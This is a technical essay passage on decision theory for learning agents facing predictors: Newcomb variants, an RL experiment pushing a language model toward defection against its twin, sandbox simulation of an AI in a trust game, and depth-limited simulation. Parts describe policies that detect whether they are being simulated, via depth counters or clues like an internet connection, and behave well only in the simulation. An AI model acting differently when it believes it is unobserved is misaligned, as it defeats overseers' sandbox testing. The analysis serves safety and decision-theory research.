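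A ratifiable policy can also be optimal. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the traveller will choose. In one version that Bell and colleagues tested, the traveller earns 10 for escaping, 5 for being caught in Aleppo, and 0 for being caught in Damascus. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is both the only ratifiable policy and the optimal one. Softmax learners, which choose at random but favour actions with higher estimates, reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

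If several policies are ratifiable, the learner may settle on a poor one. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with a copy, and each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, since switching to A while the copy still chooses B earns nothing, but it earns half as much as always choosing A.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a learner settles on a policy. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy chooses each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner takes its favourite action except for a small and shrinking share of experiments, so it never mixes evenly and never settles. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even softmax learners that cool slowly almost surely fail to settle. In experiments with a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty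 for a loss is ten times the reward for a win, epsilon-greedy learners cycled through the actions over longer and longer periods.

Another theorem applies to learners that become nearly deterministic at each step, such as the epsilon-greedy ones. If such a learner keeps choosing several actions a positive share of the time in the long run, those actions must earn the same reward when the policy takes them every time. This rules out a permanent mixture in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing every time earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing every time earns $1,000.

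Bell and colleagues did not analyse policy-gradient algorithms, but the calculation above suggests that these algorithms are under the same pressure in Newcomb's problem when the forecast is an independent draw.

### A language model trained against its own answers

A more recent experiment shows the same pressure acting on a large language model. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Kimi K2.6 trained on prompts that described a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of the same model. Each instance earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

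For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it in proportion to how far its score exceeded the group's average. The other answers stood in for the copy, and each answer received credit only for its own action. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperating answer scores −1/15 and each defecting answer scores 16/15, so training favours defection.

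The slopes have the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem. If the model cooperates with probability p and the two draws are independent, its expected payoff is p, so the true slope is +1. Holding the other player's action fixed gives a slope of −1, because defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Training drove the model to defect and converged after 70 steps.

The change extended beyond the training prompts. In 1,000 samples of an open-ended question about which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to answer causal decision theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

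The experimenters used a very simplified set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that anyone would train a commercial model directly on such prompts. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, where the pressure may be weaker and noisier. The untrained model often reasoned its way to cooperating, so the experiment shows that being able to reason about its copy does not protect a model from this pressure.

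### An agent that evaluates whole policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that chooses among policies instead of learning values for actions. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set.

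In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as the policy does it, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. The expected payoff is

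10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The slope of the expected payoff with respect to p is 20α − 11, which is zero at an accuracy of α = 0.55. Always one-boxing is best above that accuracy, and always two-boxing is best below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. If the predictor guesses randomly, one-boxing earns $5 on average and two-boxing earns $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of the threshold.

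This result shows less about learning than the title may suggest. The agent had the complete payoff table and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues state that it had nothing to learn. It calculated the expected payoff of each policy on a list and picked the best. An agent with ordinary probabilities could do the same if it knew that the forecast depends on the policy. The experiment supports evaluating policies as a whole, but it does not show how an agent would discover this dependence from rewards.

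Aryal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agent does learn, but its rewards did not depend on its policy. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, and in risky worlds the one that looked better could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of the losses of an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly assumed most worlds were safe. But when most worlds really were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall of 39.6 relative to the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct assumptions.

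### When simulation has a price

So far the environment has run the policy every time and at no cost. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games where one player can choose whether to pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she walks away in every equilibrium, because Bobble would very probably have the system defect.

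Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and see what it will do. Walking away is still an equilibrium if Bobble is likely to defect. But there is also a new one, in which Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.

Each side's behaviour keeps the other indifferent. Alice trusts blindly one time in six, and Bobble earns $150,000 if it defects then, so defecting earns it $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice expects, in thousands of dollars, 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 18 − 25d from simulating. These are equal when d is 0.07. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she walked away.

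If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates Bobble five sixths of the time because Bobble's payoffs have not changed, but Bobble's rate of defection falls in proportion to the price. At $3,000, it would defect 3 per cent of the time. Above $20,000, the equilibrium disappears because Alice would do better to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

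In other games, simulation can hurt. It never benefits the simulated player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It can also hurt both players. In one example, two partners could each earn 100 from a joint project, but one of them would then have to protect their share with a four-letter password. If the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money, so the project never starts. Even when simulation is free and optional, it can leave the simulator worse off, because it lets the simulated player credibly commit to a move that forces a concession.

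These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random choice, which is equivalent to the single shared draw. This assumption matters for training as well as for equilibrium. Suppose Bobble trains its system by reward and Alice simulates at a fixed rate. If the simulation reveals the action that the system will take, cooperation earns more than defection whenever she simulates more than five sixths of the time, so training favours cooperation. If the simulation is an independent draw, Alice's decision to trust no longer depends on the action that the system actually takes. Whenever she does trust it, defecting earns $150,000 and cooperating earns $25,000. A learner that credits only the real action would then move towards defection, however often Alice simulated.

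Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the AI system either does not notice the simulation or cannot react to it, and that Alice simulates the system she will actually deal with. The second assumption could fail if Bobble gives her false code or changes the code after sharing it.

### What the agent can learn without access

An agent without access to the predictor's code cannot run the predictor, but in principle it could still work out from experience alone what the predictor does. An agent that looked only at its recent choices might miss the pattern, because if the forecast is an independent draw and p stays the same, the contents of the opaque box are uncorrelated with the agent's actions. Whichever action the agent takes in a given run, the box is full 90 per cent of the time when p is 0.9 and 10 per cent of the time when p is 0.1. To find the pattern, the agent would have to compare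 periods in which its policy differed, which requires some record of its past behaviour. The small agents in the button experiment had no obvious way to do this.

A language model may need only a description of another agent to form a rough model of it. In the experiment with Kimi K2.6, one prompt described two market vendors choosing whether to hold or cut their prices, and mentioned that the other vendor was an instance of the same model reading the same text. The model could not run the other instance or see its answer, but in a sample from the first step of training it concluded that their reasoning would match, that it was in effect choosing for both of them, and that it should hold its price. That one sentence about the other vendor had given it a rough model of its counterpart, though the match would not be perfect because the model's answers are random samples.

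A model of this kind can bring back cases that no predictor can forecast correctly, even though it does not restart the regress. A contrarian policy that estimates the forecast accurately enough can act against it without calling the predictor.

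## Agents that work out the prediction before they choose

An agent can work out a forecast exactly, without restarting the regress, if the predictor never runs the agent. A predictor with little computing power might instead reason from the agent's code about what the agent will do. This reasoning ends after a fixed number of steps, so an agent with more computing power can repeat it and learn the forecast before choosing. In Newcomb's problem, learning the forecast this way can reduce the agent's payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

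Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor". The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed it, and the pseudonymous author cousin_it (2011) presented it on the forum LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem*.

### How the stronger agent ends up with less

Suppose the predictor searches for a short proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds one. Two agents face it:

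```
def predictor(source):
    if short_proof_exists(source, "takes one box"):
        return "one-box"
    return "two-box"

def looking_agent():
    forecast = predictor(source_of_looking_agent)
    if forecast == "one-box":
        return "two-box"    # $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000
    return "two-box"        # $1,000 instead of $0

def plain_agent():
    return "one-box"
```

The predictor tries every proof up to a fixed length, so it always halts. For the plain agent, it immediately finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and the agent receives $1,000,000. For the looking agent, it finds no such proof, because both branches of the program return "two-box", so it leaves the box empty. The looking agent then repeats the search, correctly concludes that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

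The looking agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, so the predictor can work out what the agent will do without knowing its own forecast. No nesting therefore occurs, and exactly one forecast is correct for each agent.

Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates each possible output of the agent's program by what would follow from it, including the effect on anyone who predicts the program. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, this leads the agent to take one box. But the reasoning works only until the agent calculates the forecast. The agent then gives that forecast a probability of 1 whatever it supposes about its own action, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.

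Evidential decision theory has the same problem. It favours one-boxing only because the choice is evidence about what is in the box, and an agent that has calculated the prediction already knows that.

Calculating the forecast does no harm by itself. An agent that ran the predictor, ignored the answer and took one box would also receive $1,000,000, provided the predictor could prove in time that the agent would take one box. An agent that would take both boxes anyway gains nothing by not calculating the forecast. The calculation hurts only an agent that would otherwise have taken one box and whose predictor can determine that it will calculate the forecast.

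### The same problem in bargaining

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which a human beats a much better predictor. In the version Gram_Stone quotes in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

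The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but has heard that it predicts people very well. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the UDT agent to foresee this and settle for what is left. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, its best reply to a 9.

The human is the weak predictor here, since a rough understanding of the agent is enough to exploit it. If the agent always wrote 5, and the human understood this, the human's best reply would also be 5. The agent loses $4 because it adapts to a number that the human chose expecting it to adapt. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better predictions can hurt an agent in this way.

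### Trusting the predictor without computing its answer

An agent can know that a forecast will be right without knowing what the forecast is. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), by the forum author orthonormal, shows how much this difference matters. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, using two standard systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA covers the whole numbers. ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics, can prove that everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true.

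In one version, the agent has stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. The agent searches for short proofs in ZFC, while the predictor searches through far longer proofs in PA. The agent can't repeat that search, but it can prove that the predictor will predict its action correctly. The agent first looks for a proof that some action brings $1,001,000 and finds none. It then finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, and takes one box.

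With the roles swapped, the agent searches through long proofs in PA, and the predictor through shorter ones in ZFC. The agent can follow the predictor's calculation to the end, but PA cannot prove that ZFC's theorems are true. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and takes both. If the forecast is two-boxing, the agent proves that taking both brings $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

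A comment under the post suggests that two-boxing may be right in the swapped version, because the agent's axioms give it no assurance that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would bring nothing, even though an agent that took one box would have found $1,000,000.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* (2015), also by orthonormal and based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the time limits. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program halts, and a second-level oracle can do the same for programs that consult a halting oracle. The agent has a second-level oracle and searches for proofs in PA, extended with every true statement that some mechanically checkable property holds for all whole numbers. The predictor has only a halting oracle, but uses ZFC. The agent again takes both boxes and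 finds the opaque one empty. If the two swap oracles and axioms, the agent takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

This cleaner version assumes oracles that no computer can implement, and it gives the losing agent no way to avoid losing. But it shows that the problem does not depend on exact step counts. Unlike the reflective oracles discussed earlier, these oracles do not give the agent and the predictor equal power.

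### The case for taking both boxes

A causal decision theorist would deny that the looking agent made a mistake. The usual argument for two-boxing, that it brings $1,000 more whatever the box contains, holds whether or not the agent has run the predictor. An agent that accepts this argument loses nothing by looking, since it would have taken both boxes anyway. On this view, the plain agent is richer because the predictor rewards programs like it, and the looking agent had no way to get the $1,000,000 when it chose.

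The usual reply is to ask why, in that case, the supposedly rational agents end up poor. Causal decision theorists can grant that they would want to be the plain agent. Anyone choosing a program before the predictor examines it has a causal reason to choose the plain agent's, because that choice affects the forecast. The two sides therefore agree about which program a developer should submit, but disagree about whether an agent already facing the boxes should act as that program would.

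Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based causal theory, which evaluates policies because predictors and simulations respond to them. An agent that follows this theory refuses to take some of its own observations into account, which Barnett defends as a virtue in an agent that needs to give others reliable assurances. In the present problem, the agent would have to disregard calculations too, since it learns the forecast by computing it. But Barnett's agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power, so there is never a time when they don't yet know the forecast.

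Neal recommended taking one box because the participant might be the predictor's simulation, whose choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box. This argument doesn't apply when the predictor only searches for proofs, because it never runs the agent, so the agent can't be a simulation.

### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well on every problem, because a problem can penalise agents just for using that theory. An environment could pay only those agents that choose by alphabetical order, for example. Defenders of one-boxing need to explain why Newcomb's problem is different, and they usually answer that its payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on how it reaches the decision.

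Chris_Leong, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, points out that this answer fails here. The predictor can forecast only agents that are simple enough, so the outcome depends on how an agent decides as well as on what it chooses. If two programs both one-box, one immediately and the other after a long calculation that no short proof can cover, then with the predictor above the first receives $1,000,000 and the second receives nothing.

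One reply argued that the problem is fair because it captures something about real bargaining, and suggested that Drescher had distilled it from the number game. Chris_Leong answered that real situations can be unfair too, and that "fair" should mean belonging to a class of problems that a single algorithm can handle optimally. Another reply questioned the use of such a class and favored looking for the decision theory that makes the best trade-offs on the problems agents will really face. Chris_Leong thought the classes were useful because work on them had led to causal decision theory and some of its rivals.

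One participant who tried to draw the boundary had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, but all of them used idealisations such as halting oracles. He had found no such class for ordinary programs, and he agreed that the agent-simulates-predictor problem fell outside all three.

Making the payoff depend only on the action doesn't guarantee fairness either. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, Diffractor (2018) discusses a problem with two boxes, one of which is shiny and worth $10 in itself. The predictor works out which box a particular theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. Anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff. But an agent that follows the targeted theory knows it will miss the $1,000 either way, so it takes the shiny box, while agents that follow other theories take the plain box and get the $1,000.

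In the reply most relevant to training, the agent and predictor interact over many rounds. If the predictor can study all the earlier rounds, it eventually learns what the agent does, however complicated the agent's code is. Only the policy then matters, and the problem looks fair again. Training repeats a situation many times, but it also changes the policy, so a slow predictor may be forecasting a policy that no longer exists.

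An agent that faces this problem still has to choose, whatever the problem is called. The remaining proposals are meant to make an agent that can compute the prediction do as well as one that can't.

### Stopping before the forecast is known

The simplest proposal is for the agent to think less. It looks for a proof that the predictor will be right about it, and acts as soon as it finds one. It never calculates the prediction itself, and a weak predictor can foresee its quick decision more easily.

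Limiting how long the agent thinks works only if the agent can prove that the forecast will match its action in fewer steps than the predictor uses. If the predictor takes a million steps and the proof takes 100,000, any limit between those numbers works, but if the proof takes two million, no limit does. The agent also needs to know roughly how many steps the predictor can take before it starts thinking. Early forms of UDT had no rule for when to stop.

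An agent may have other reasons to compute the prediction. If an environment paid a bonus for reporting it, an agent that refused to compute it would lose the bonus. The agent would do better to commit to taking only one box, then run the predictor, and keep the commitment after seeing the prediction.

### Choosing a policy early and acting late

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) turns this into a definite procedure. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it can prove or refute them. The algorithm simulates a market in which programs bet on the statements, and it uses the prices as probabilities. The prices become more sensible as the market runs for more stages.

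An ordinary agent of this kind runs the market for all n stages that its computing power allows, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The new agent uses the prices at a much earlier stage, f(n), to choose a policy. It then runs the market to stage n and follows the policy, which specifies how to use the better information. The agent's action can therefore depend on everything it learns after stage f(n), including the forecast, but the forecast cannot influence which policy it chooses.

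The predictor runs its own market to a stage g(n), which lies between f(n) and n, so it can reproduce the agent's choice of policy but not everything the agent does afterwards. At stage f(n) the forecast is still uncertain, and the early prices reflect that a one-boxing policy tends to coincide with a full box, so the agent picks a one-boxing policy.

How often the agent one-boxes depends on the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the agent can one-box just over 95 per cent of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent does best by always one-boxing.

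The method depends on choosing f well. If the agent stops too late, it already knows the forecast, and if it stops too early, the prices are close to meaningless. One suggestion is f(n) = log(n). With the natural logarithm, an agent that can run a million stages would choose its policy after about 14, which is very little thought. The guarantees apply in the limit as n grows, and abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on f.

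In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but also give more control to a stage that has too little information. He thinks no general solution exists, because an agent can work out which information to ignore only by thinking about that information, unless it happens to start with the right assumptions.

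Policy selection also appears to fail in the Troll Bridge problem. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, only if the agent crosses during one of the random experiments it uses to learn. Crossing by choice is therefore safe. But if the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would lead to 0. Under Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. So the agent eventually proves that crossing leads to 0, and stops crossing. A smaller f only delays this. The argument is a sketch that abramdemski had not checked in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted in the comments that it works.

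When two policy-selecting agents play the number game against each other, each would like to fix its demand before working out the other's. If both commit early to 9, both get nothing. It is unclear how agents with different choices of f would affect each other, though abramdemski expects the difference to matter a great deal.

### Testing models of the environment

Asymptotic decision theory, which Diffractor describes, starts from the way an ordinary logical-inductor agent learns to two-box and so earns less. The agent faces the problem repeatedly, usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally trying the other. The predictor is too weak to foresee these rare experiments, so each time a one-boxing agent tries taking both boxes, it finds the opaque box full and collects the extra $1,000. The agent then shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor responds by leaving the opaque box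 empty, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round.

The alternative gives the agent a list of models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a whole agent as input and returns a payoff. The agent discards any model that, given the agent itself as input, does not return the payoffs the agent actually receives. It then adopts the remaining model with the highest attainable payoff and does what is best under that model.

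Suppose the list contains two models. In one, the opaque box is full if the agent is a one-boxer, and in the other, it is always empty. Both correctly predict that a habitual two-boxer gets $1,000, so both pass the test. The agent adopts the first model because it predicts $1,000,000 for a one-boxer, and starts taking one box. If that model is correct, the money appears once the predictor expects the agent to one-box. If the box stays empty, the model fails the test and the agent goes back to taking both boxes.

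This relies on a finite list that includes a correct model, and on prompt feedback after each round. With an infinite list, an optimistic agent can keep choosing a harmful action forever. For example, suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but for every number n the list includes a model in which the button gives n shocks and then rewards every later press. However many shocks the agent has had, some model consistent with them predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

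The theory also handles each choice separately, so it does not extend naturally to sequences of choices. Its original proof of optimality relies on the false assumption that a mixture of equally good policies is just as good. In a game where two players with the same policy earn 1 if they make the same move and 0 otherwise, always choosing A and always choosing B both earn 1, but an independent 50/50 mixture earns 0.5 on average because the moves match only half the time. Diffractor proposed a new conjecture about when the theory performs well, but could neither prove nor refute it, and suspected it was false.

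### What training would favour

A training environment could create this problem by using a small, cheap model to forecast a large one. Suppose the large model has a code tool and can run the small model before choosing. With probability q it does so and takes both boxes. Otherwise it takes one box without looking. Suppose also that the forecaster estimates q correctly and puts $1,000,000 × (1 − q) in the opaque box. The average reward is

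1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000q

If a larger reasoning budget raises q from 0 to 0.2, the average reward falls from $1,000,000 to $800,200, so the model's extra ability lowers its score on the task.

A method that compares the average rewards of whole policies would push q back down, favouring policies that don't compute the forecast or that compute it and take one box regardless. An algorithm that credits only the actions in each run would raise q. The box holds the same amount in every run under the same policy, so runs that compute the forecast and take both boxes earn $1,000 more than the others. A model that computed the forecast but took only one box would also learn to take both, since the second box adds $1,000 in every run. The theorem of Bell and colleagues gives a similar result for value-based learners, for which two-boxing has the higher value whatever forecast they have computed.

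The result changes if the forecast responds to the individual run. Suppose the environment reads the opening of the model's reasoning and fills the box only if the model has not started to run the forecaster. Running the forecaster then costs the model $1,000,000 within the same run, so an ordinary policy gradient discourages it. But the most profitable behaviour is to take both boxes without running the forecaster, which earns $1,001,000. Training would remove any use of the forecaster that the environment can detect, but would still favour two-boxing unless the environment also forecast the final choice.

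## Simulation cut off at a fixed depth

A depth limit lets the agent and the predictor simulate each other only a set number of times. The designer chooses that number and a default prediction, which the innermost predictor returns without simulating anything. Both choices affect which policy earns the most. Adding one level can reduce a policy's earnings from $1,001,000 to nothing.

### The depth-limited predictor

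A predictor of depth d runs a copy of the agent that has access to a predictor of depth d − 1. That predictor runs another copy with access to depth d − 2, and so on down to depth 0, where the predictor returns the default. In the program below, the environment hands each copy the forecast from the level beneath it, so the copies don't have to make the calls themselves:

```
def predictor(policy, depth):
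    if depth == 0:
        return default
    forecast = predictor(policy, depth - 1)
    return policy(forecast)

def newcomb(policy, depth):
    forecast = predictor(policy, depth)
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one-box" else 0
    action = policy(forecast)
    if action == "one-box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

If π is the policy and P(d) is the forecast at depth d, then

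P(0) = default, P(d) = π(P(d − 1)), and the real action is π(P(d)).

Each forecast is the policy's response to the forecast one level below, and the real action is the policy's response to the last forecast. The real agent reads the same forecast that the environment used to decide whether to fill the box, so it knows whether the box is full.

The program runs the policy d + 1 times, so it always halts if the policy does. It can take much longer if the copies call the predictor themselves. If every copy calls it twice, a forecast at depth 20 takes more than a million runs of the policy.

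### Four policies

A deterministic policy whose only input is the forecast is one of the four from the earlier table: always one-boxing, always two-boxing, copying the forecast, or doing the opposite. For a depth of at least 1, their payoffs are as follows.

| Policy | Default one-box, even depth | Default one-box, odd depth | Default two-box, even depth | Default two-box, odd depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
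| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Copies the forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The first two policies ignore the forecast, so the default has no effect on them if the predictor simulates them at least once. The copying policy passes the default up unchanged through every level, so its payoff depends only on the default, regardless of how many levels are simulated.

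The contrarian policy reverses the forecast at every level. Suppose the default is one-boxing and the depth is 2. The first copy reads "one-box" and takes both boxes, so the second copy reads "two-box" and takes only the opaque box. The environment therefore fills the opaque box, and the real agent reads "one-box" and takes both for $1,001,000. Depth 3 adds one more reversal, so the environment leaves the opaque box empty, and the real agent reads "two-box" and takes only that box.

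Two combinations close this loophole: a one-boxing default with an odd depth, and a two-boxing default with an even depth of at least 2. In both, no deterministic policy that sees only the forecast can earn more than $1,000,000. The copying policy ties with always one-boxing under the first combination but earns $1,000 under the second. A designer who wants always one-boxing to be the only best policy therefore needs the second combination. At depth 0, the predictor never runs the policy, so always two-boxing is best whatever the default.

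### Policies that choose at random

Most trained policies sample their actions, which weakens the effect of the default. As before, let a be the probability that the policy one-boxes after reading "one-box", and b the probability that it one-boxes after reading "two-box". If every copy makes its own draw, the probability q(k) that the forecast at depth k is "one-box" follows the rule

q(k + 1) = b + (a − b) × q(k),

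and the average payoff is 1,000,000 × q(d) + 1,000 × (1 − q(d + 1)). Each extra level multiplies the influence of the default by a − b. This factor is 1 for the copying policy and −1 for the contrarian, so for them the influence never fades. For any policy that sometimes deviates from these two, it does.

A contrarian that does the opposite only 90 per cent of the time has an a − b of −0.8. With a one-boxing default, it averages about $821,000 at depth 2 and $244,000 at depth 3, but about $506,000 at depth 20 and $496,000 at depth 21. A designer who expects noisy policies can therefore worry less about whether the depth is odd or even, provided there are enough levels. But if training has made the policy nearly deterministic, it takes far more levels for the default to stop mattering.

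### What training finds

As before, if the draws are independent, a learner that credits only the real action moves towards always two-boxing, at any depth and with either default. It does so more steadily than when the forecast was hidden, because the forecast shows whether the opaque box is full.

In the hidden version, giving the copies and the real agent the same random draw corrected the learner's estimate. This is less dependable here because the copies may read a different forecast from the real agent. Suppose the policy one-boxes half the time after either forecast. With a shared draw, the real agent one-boxes whenever it reads "one-box" and two-boxes whenever it reads "two-box". A learner that compares actions under the same forecast then can't make the comparison, because it sees only one action after each forecast.

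A method that scores whole policies by their average reward would find the largest entry in the relevant column of the table. If the designer has chosen the wrong depth, the largest entry is the contrarian's.

### When the agent can see its level

The contrarian earns $1,001,000 by using the forecast as a crude level counter. Forecasts alternate, so the real agent reads one forecast and the copy directly below it reads the other. An agent that can see the depth directly doesn't need the forecast for this. Suppose the observation includes the depth of the predictor whose forecast the agent is reading, and the environment always starts at depth 5. The real agent sees a 5, and the copies see 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A policy that two-boxes when it sees a 5 and one-boxes otherwise earns $1,001,000 with either default, and choosing an even starting depth instead wouldn't prevent this.

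Ordinary training may find this policy by accident. The real agent only ever sees a 5, so a learner that assigns credit to real actions learns to two-box when it sees a 5 and gets no direct feedback about lower numbers. If the policy stores a separate entry for each observation and initially one-boxes, it keeps one-boxing in the simulations. A neural network is more likely to generalize the change from 5 to 4, and once the copy that sees a 4 also two-boxes, the payoff falls to $1,000.

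The designer can hide the counter or draw the starting depth at random. If the depth is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, an agent that sees a 10 must be real, so it can safely take both boxes, which raises its average payoff by $100. Two-boxing at 9 as well would add another $100 from the runs that start at 9. But in the runs that start at 10, the copy whose action determines whether the box is filled sees a 9, so the agent would lose $1,000,000 in a tenth of all runs. In general, two-boxing at a given number raises the average payoff only if the environment is more than 1,000 times as likely to start there as one level higher. An agent could still learn that it is real from other clues, such as the time of day or a working internet connection.

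### The same counter in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The program that runs its opponent and returns the same move can also use a counter:

```
def copier(n):
    def play(opponent):
        if n == 0:
            return "give"
        return opponent(copier(n - 1))
    return play
```

Copier 10 runs its opponent against copier 9, which runs the opponent against copier 8, and so on down to copier 0, which always gives. Two copiers playing each other both give, whatever their starting numbers. An opponent that knows the starting number is 10 can exploit the copier by giving to copier 9 and taking from copier 10. The opponent then ends with 4 instead of 3, and copier 10 ends with nothing.

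To do this, the opponent needs to know in advance which number the real copier starts with. Reading the counter is not enough, because an opponent that sees a 10 may be in the real game against copier 10 or in a simulation run by copier 11, and it has to respond the same way in both. Suppose it gives to copiers below some number m and takes from the rest. If the copier starts below m, both players end with 3. If it starts exactly at m, the opponent gets 4. If it starts above m, the copier sees the opponent take in the simulation and takes too, so both end with 1. When the starting number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, setting m at 1,000 earns the opponent an average of 3.001. Setting it at 999 earns 2.999, which is worse than the 3 it would get by always giving.

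So8res, who entered a 2013 tournament on LessWrong, recommended programs of this kind to the other entrants. He suggested starting at 3 plus a random number below 1,000. The 3 allowed for opponents that took from unconditional givers and from copiers numbered 1, both of which he expected to be common targets.

The innermost answer can also lead both players to take in the real game. Suppose an opponent takes from any program that gives unconditionally, and otherwise copies the program it faces. It takes from copier 0, so copier 1 takes as well. The opponent copies copier 1 and takes, so copier 2 also takes. This continues up to the real game, even though at every level above copier 0 each player would have given if the other had.

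### Level-k reasoning

Economists use a similar chain, called level-k reasoning, to describe how people play an unfamiliar game. A level-0 player follows a simple default, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the standard example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, trying to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's numbers. Random guesses average 50, so level 1 guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22. Guesses at higher levels approach 0, the only guess that is a best reply when everyone else makes it too.

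The guesses converge here because each step reduces the effect of the starting point, as extra levels do for a noisy policy. In other games, such as Matching Pennies, the guesses cycle. One player does best by copying the opponent's move and the other by doing the opposite, so the recommended moves repeat every four levels.

The main difference is in how each level uses the answer from the level below. A level-k player treats the other player's move as fixed and plays the best reply to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking is the best reply to either move, so every level from 1 upwards takes. The copier makes its move depend on the opponent's instead of calculating a best reply, which is why two copiers can both give. A level-k player may also be wrong about the other player's level, whereas the depth-limited predictor runs the level below.

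### Limits on time

A designer who can't add a counter to other people's programs can still stop them after a fixed time, but a timeout also needs a default answer. Suppose the predictor gives the policy one second and returns the default if it hasn't answered by then. If the default is one-boxing, a policy that waits two seconds and then takes both boxes earns $1,001,000, as long as the environment allows the real agent more time. If the default is two-boxing, stalling gains nothing, but a slow policy that always takes one box gets nothing.

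Nested timeouts can also cut off simulations that a counter would have allowed to finish. If each program gives its opponent one second, the outermost timer starts first and runs out first, so the outermost program returns the default before any of the inner programs has finished.

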